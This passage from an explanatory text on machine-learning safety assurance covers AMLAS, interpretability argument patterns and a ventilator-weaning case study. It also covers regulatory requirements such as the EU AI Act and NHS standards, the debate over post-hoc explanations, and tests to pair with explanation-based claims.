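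The test with 300 pasted copyright tags fits this structure. The claim is that adding a tag changes the horse classifier's answer on less than 1% of untagged pictures. The evidence is 300 unchanged answers, and the argument is the calculation that a model that fails this claim would rarely pass the test. The case also has to state its assumptions, such as that the pictures classified in use will resemble the test pictures.

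Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. They put the main claim at the top and break it down into smaller claims until each one has evidence to support it. A diamond marks any unfinished branch, so reviewers can see the gaps.

### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while developing the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) goes through its six stages using the example of a car that must recognise stop signs, but doesn't assign explanation methods to the stages. The suggestions in the last column of the table come mostly from *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) and *The Role of Explainability in Assuring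 Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022).

| Stage | Stop-sign example | Where explanations can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres | Hardly at all, since there is no model yet |
| 2. Requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare | As a requirement, for example that users get a reason with each answer |
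| 3. Data | Images from a comparable camera, with signs found on UK roads | Prototypes, which are typical examples that summarise a large data set |
| 4. Training | Choose between candidate models and record the reasons | Training examples that contributed most to an error |
| 5. Verification | Test on new and difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog | Feature importance and counterfactuals |
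| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests on the car's hardware, then monitor the detector | Explanations for users, and monitoring of how explanations change |

Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and location errors in one score. The second stage includes showing that a detector that scores 0.90 meets the safety requirements from the first stage.

The fifth stage, verification, has to be independent of development, so the developers must not have used the verification images. If an engineer studies explanations of those images and then repairs the model, the images have influenced development and the final test needs new ones. Engineers should therefore debug with explanations of the development data.

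Researchers have applied AMLAS to sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, not for large language models.

### Arguing that a model is interpretable enough

Ward and Habli provide a reusable argument that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Engineers specify the model, the context and the kind of interpretability they need, then defend three choices.

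The explanation method has to provide the right kind of information and be faithful to the model. Its explanations also have to reach the right people at the right time and place, in a format they can understand. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may only need to produce one after an incident.

Their example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease from retinal scans. One network turns the scan into a map of tissue types, and a second network uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians normally work in the same two steps, so they can follow the system's logic and look at the map themselves. The map is faithful in a useful sense because it is the second network's input. But this faithfulness comes from the system's design, and nobody explains either network individually. The example therefore doesn't show that a post-hoc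 method would satisfy the pattern.

A model can satisfy the pattern and still be unsafe. The attribution (2, 0) for the untagged horse is faithful, and an engineer could give it to the right reviewer at the right time in a readable form, but the model would still label a tagged cat as a horse. Ward and Habli intend their argument as one part of a wider assurance case, and they warn that even very faithful explanations can mislead users.

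### A worked case: weaning patients from a ventilator

Jia and colleagues built a partial safety case for a model used with patients on mechanical ventilation, who breathe through a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long puts the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The model uses 25 features from intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will be ready to have the tube removed in the next hour. The safety requirement is that this prediction is timely.

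The researchers chose a convolutional network because it had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. They judged this gain large enough to accept a model that needs post-hoc explanations. However, their comparison leaves out generalised additive models, which they list among the interpretable options. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.748, less than the single tree. This is unusual and may mean that the alternatives needed more tuning.

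Researchers used influence functions to decide which patients to include when training a network to predict whether a patient still needs ventilation. Some patients had needed their breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal, possibly because doctors had removed it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without them, and overall accuracy differed only slightly. They then picked a test case in which the network trained without these patients correctly predicted that the patient still needed ventilation, but the other network did not. Of the 15 training cases that did most harm to the other network's prediction, three were patients who had needed the tube again. The researchers therefore left this group out of the training data.

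That is weak evidence for the decision. If these patients made up a fifth of the training data, chance alone would put about three of them among the 15. Both networks already existed, so comparing how often each wrongly classified a patient as ready across the whole test set would have been more informative.

The researchers measured feature importance with DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between a model's outputs for a given input and a reference input. Like integrated gradients, it assigns importance to a feature whose effect has saturated, whereas the plain gradient would assign none. The reference input in this study set every feature to its lowest value. On average, the most important features were the level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking agreed with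 clinicians' opinions and the published literature, which the researchers took as evidence that the model had learnt valid clinical associations.

The choice of reference makes the result for gender hard to interpret. If the data record gender as 0 or 1, the reference value is 0, so every patient recorded as 0 gets an attribution of 0 for gender, however much the model uses it. Switching the recorded gender and measuring the change in the prediction would be a better test.

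A clinically plausible feature can also be a shortcut. Clinicians set the ventilator's mode, and they may change it because they have already decided to start weaning the patient. A model that relies on the mode may then be predicting that decision too late to help them. An engineer could check this by testing the model only on hours before any such change.

Jia and colleagues examined robustness by generating three counterfactuals for one patient with a score of 0.93, where a score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The counterfactuals scored 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36, and changed five, nine and five features respectively. They concluded that at least five features have to change to reverse the prediction, which they count as robustness for this patient.

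But the method doesn't guarantee that it finds the smallest change. All three counterfactuals lower the same airway pressure from 10 to 5, change the ventilator's mode and record a successful trial of unaided breathing. Some of the other changes are very small, such as a breathing rate of 26 per minute instead of 24. The three shared changes, or even one of them, might be enough to reverse the answer. An engineer could check by running the model a few more times. A long distance to the nearest counterfactual isn't always good, because a model that recommended ventilation for everyone would have no counterfactuals and would look perfectly robust.

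The next table shows how the researchers used these results in their safety case.

| Explanation | Claim it supports | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Other training decisions, such as the choice of parameters |
| Average feature importance | The model has learnt valid clinical associations | Whether clinicians should trust the model |
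| Counterfactuals | The model is robust for one patient | Robustness for other patients |

The researchers also left the branches on data quality and software correctness unfinished, and they see no role for explanations in the software correctness branch. They conclude that explanations are valuable in safety assurance but not sufficient. Hospitals had not used the model, and the researchers say deployment would often need further evidence from clinical trials.

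### Carrying evidence to a new context

Engineers who reuse a model would also like to reuse its safety evidence. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues start from a network trained for an autonomous truck and argue that the truck and the car see similar scenes. Some of the training images come from Germany, so the engineers have to remove signs that don't appear on UK roads. The car's hardware stores the network's weights less precisely than the development computer, so they also have to repeat the verification tests on that hardware. AMLAS includes a log of such deployment assumptions, which engineers check before release and monitor afterwards.

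Some evidence remains valid when the context changes, such as records of where the training data came from and who labelled it. But test results apply to one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

Even with identical weights, a test result depends on the test conditions. Suppose a detector reports a sign that isn't there in 0.5% of clear frames and 4% of foggy ones. If 10% of frames are foggy, the overall rate is 0.85%, which meets the 1% limit in the stop-sign example. In a place where half of the frames are foggy, the same detector's overall rate is 2.25%, which exceeds the limit. If the fog and the signs are similar in both places, the engineer can reuse the separate rates for clear and foggy frames, but not the overall rate.

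Explanations can help check whether the old features suit the new task. For example, a car's camera is lower than a truck's, so signs appear in a different part of the image. If attribution maps highlight the road around a sign, an engineer has reason to suspect the network uses the sign's position, and can test this by moving the sign. Maps that highlight only the sign are less informative, because an inherited shortcut may not appear in any of the target images. In medicine, Jia and colleagues suggest looking at the training examples behind an error, which may reveal patient groups that are common in the new hospital but rare in the training data.

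Reuse is harder when another company controls the model. Lee and colleagues point out that a provider may update a language model without notice, so the owner of a system built on it can't freeze the version that the safety case describes. The owner then has to check evidence from the old version against the new one, and may not know when to do this.

### What laws and standards ask for

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any capabilities that help to explain the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the instructions must state the system's accuracy. Neither article prescribes a post-hoc method, so a provider could also comply by using an interpretable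 model.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy health software. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), neither standard defines how to provide evidence of an AI model's interpretability.

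Most other documents make recommendations. In 2021 the medical device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published principles for good machine learning practice, which cover the performance of the human and the AI as a team and clear information for users. Jia and colleagues based their validation claims partly on the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's guidance on evaluating medical software.

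In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for pilots and other users. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the aerospace and defence company Thales, lists explainability analysis among the ways to verify a model, alongside robustness and scenario testing. The EASA paper is guidance and the Thales paper is a company's position, so neither is legally binding.

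The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a technical report on functional safety and AI (TR 5469, 2024), which contains information for engineers but no requirements. Their technical specification TS 6254 (2025) describes approaches to explainability. Both documents are voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes them binding.

### A proposal for the NHS

Gigiu proposes to add explanations to the documents that the NHS standards already require. Average feature importance would go into the hazard log, and explanations of individual cases would support validation. Clinicians would check whether they can use the explanations, the safety case would summarise the findings, and engineers would monitor changes in the explanations after release.

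The paper illustrates this with a simulated model that predicts sepsis. SHAP values suggested that the model relied too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The engineers would record this as a hazard and retrain the model on augmented data. In the example, retraining balances the features better, and LIME explanations then match the expected physiology. These results don't show whether retraining reduces the recorded hazard of missing patients.

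Gigiu wrote in November 2025 that the framework still needed testing in a live NHS setting, and suggested a pilot in the AI Airlock, a UK programme for trying out medical AI. The paper itself says that explanations should complement tests of performance and bias. Monitoring explanations has the same limitation here as elsewhere: it can't detect a change in the right answers alone. (For monitoring after release, Gigiu cites Articles 61–62 of the EU AI Act, which are the numbers from the 2021 proposal. The provision is Article 72 in the final Act.)

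### Should high-stakes decisions rely on post-hoc explanations?

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models instead. Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model, which would then be unnecessary. She also objects that a saliency map shows which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that knowing how a model reached an answer isn't enough for a doctor to decide whether to accept it. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) summarise and reply to criticisms of post-hoc explanations in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*.

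Rudin's main argument applies to explanations meant to replace the whole model. A partial explanation can be correct about what it covers, as (2, 0) is for the untagged horse, but the danger is that a reader relies on it for something it leaves out.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors already rely on explanations from human experts, which often don't describe how the experts reached their judgements. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. In a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024), radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions in chest X-rays when they saw heat maps as well as the AI's predictions. The heat maps made experts more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

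But Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations sometimes made people defer more to the AI, and Jesus and colleagues (2021) found cases where human-AI teams performed worse with explanations than without them. Hatherley and colleagues suggest remedies, such as asking clinicians to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation.

The comparison with human experts is not much help in an assurance case. A hospital has other reasons to trust a doctor, including training and a record of past work, and the assurance case has to provide something equivalent for the model. The X-ray study is stronger evidence, but it supports a claim about radiologists and AI working together. It doesn't show that the model is free of shortcuts, and Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that explanations can reliably reveal shortcuts.

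Both sides can therefore be right, since the critics mostly object to using explanations as proof that a model's reasoning is sound, while the defenders mostly argue that explanations help the model's users. An engineer should still try an interpretable model first. Jia and colleagues also prefer one when it performs about as well, so the incomplete comparison in the ventilation study matters.

### Matching each claim with a test

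An explanation in an assurance case should come with a test that could show the claim to be false.

| Claim | Explanation evidence | Weakness | Test to go with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a group of training examples makes the model safer | Influential examples behind an error | One error may not be typical | Train with and without the group, then compare dangerous errors on the whole test set |
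| The model relies on valid features | Average feature importance | An average can hide subgroups, and a plausible feature can be a shortcut | Change or withhold the feature and measure worst-group accuracy |
| The model does not use a known shortcut | Attribution maps | Maps can miss the shortcut or raise false alarms | Add the shortcut to a random sample of inputs and count changed answers |
| Small input changes do not reverse the answer | Counterfactuals | The search may miss a smaller change | Test many small changes, or use formal verification where the model is small enough |
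| Evidence for the source model holds in the new context | Similar attributions on old and new data | Both data sets may lack the inputs that reveal a fault | Repeat verification on the new hardware and under each new condition |
| The model remains reliable in use | Stable explanations over time | The right answers can change while explanations stay the same | Check a regular sample against correct labels |
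| Users can recognise wrong answers | An explanation with each prediction | Users may trust the model too much | Run a trial with and without explanations that includes wrong predictions |
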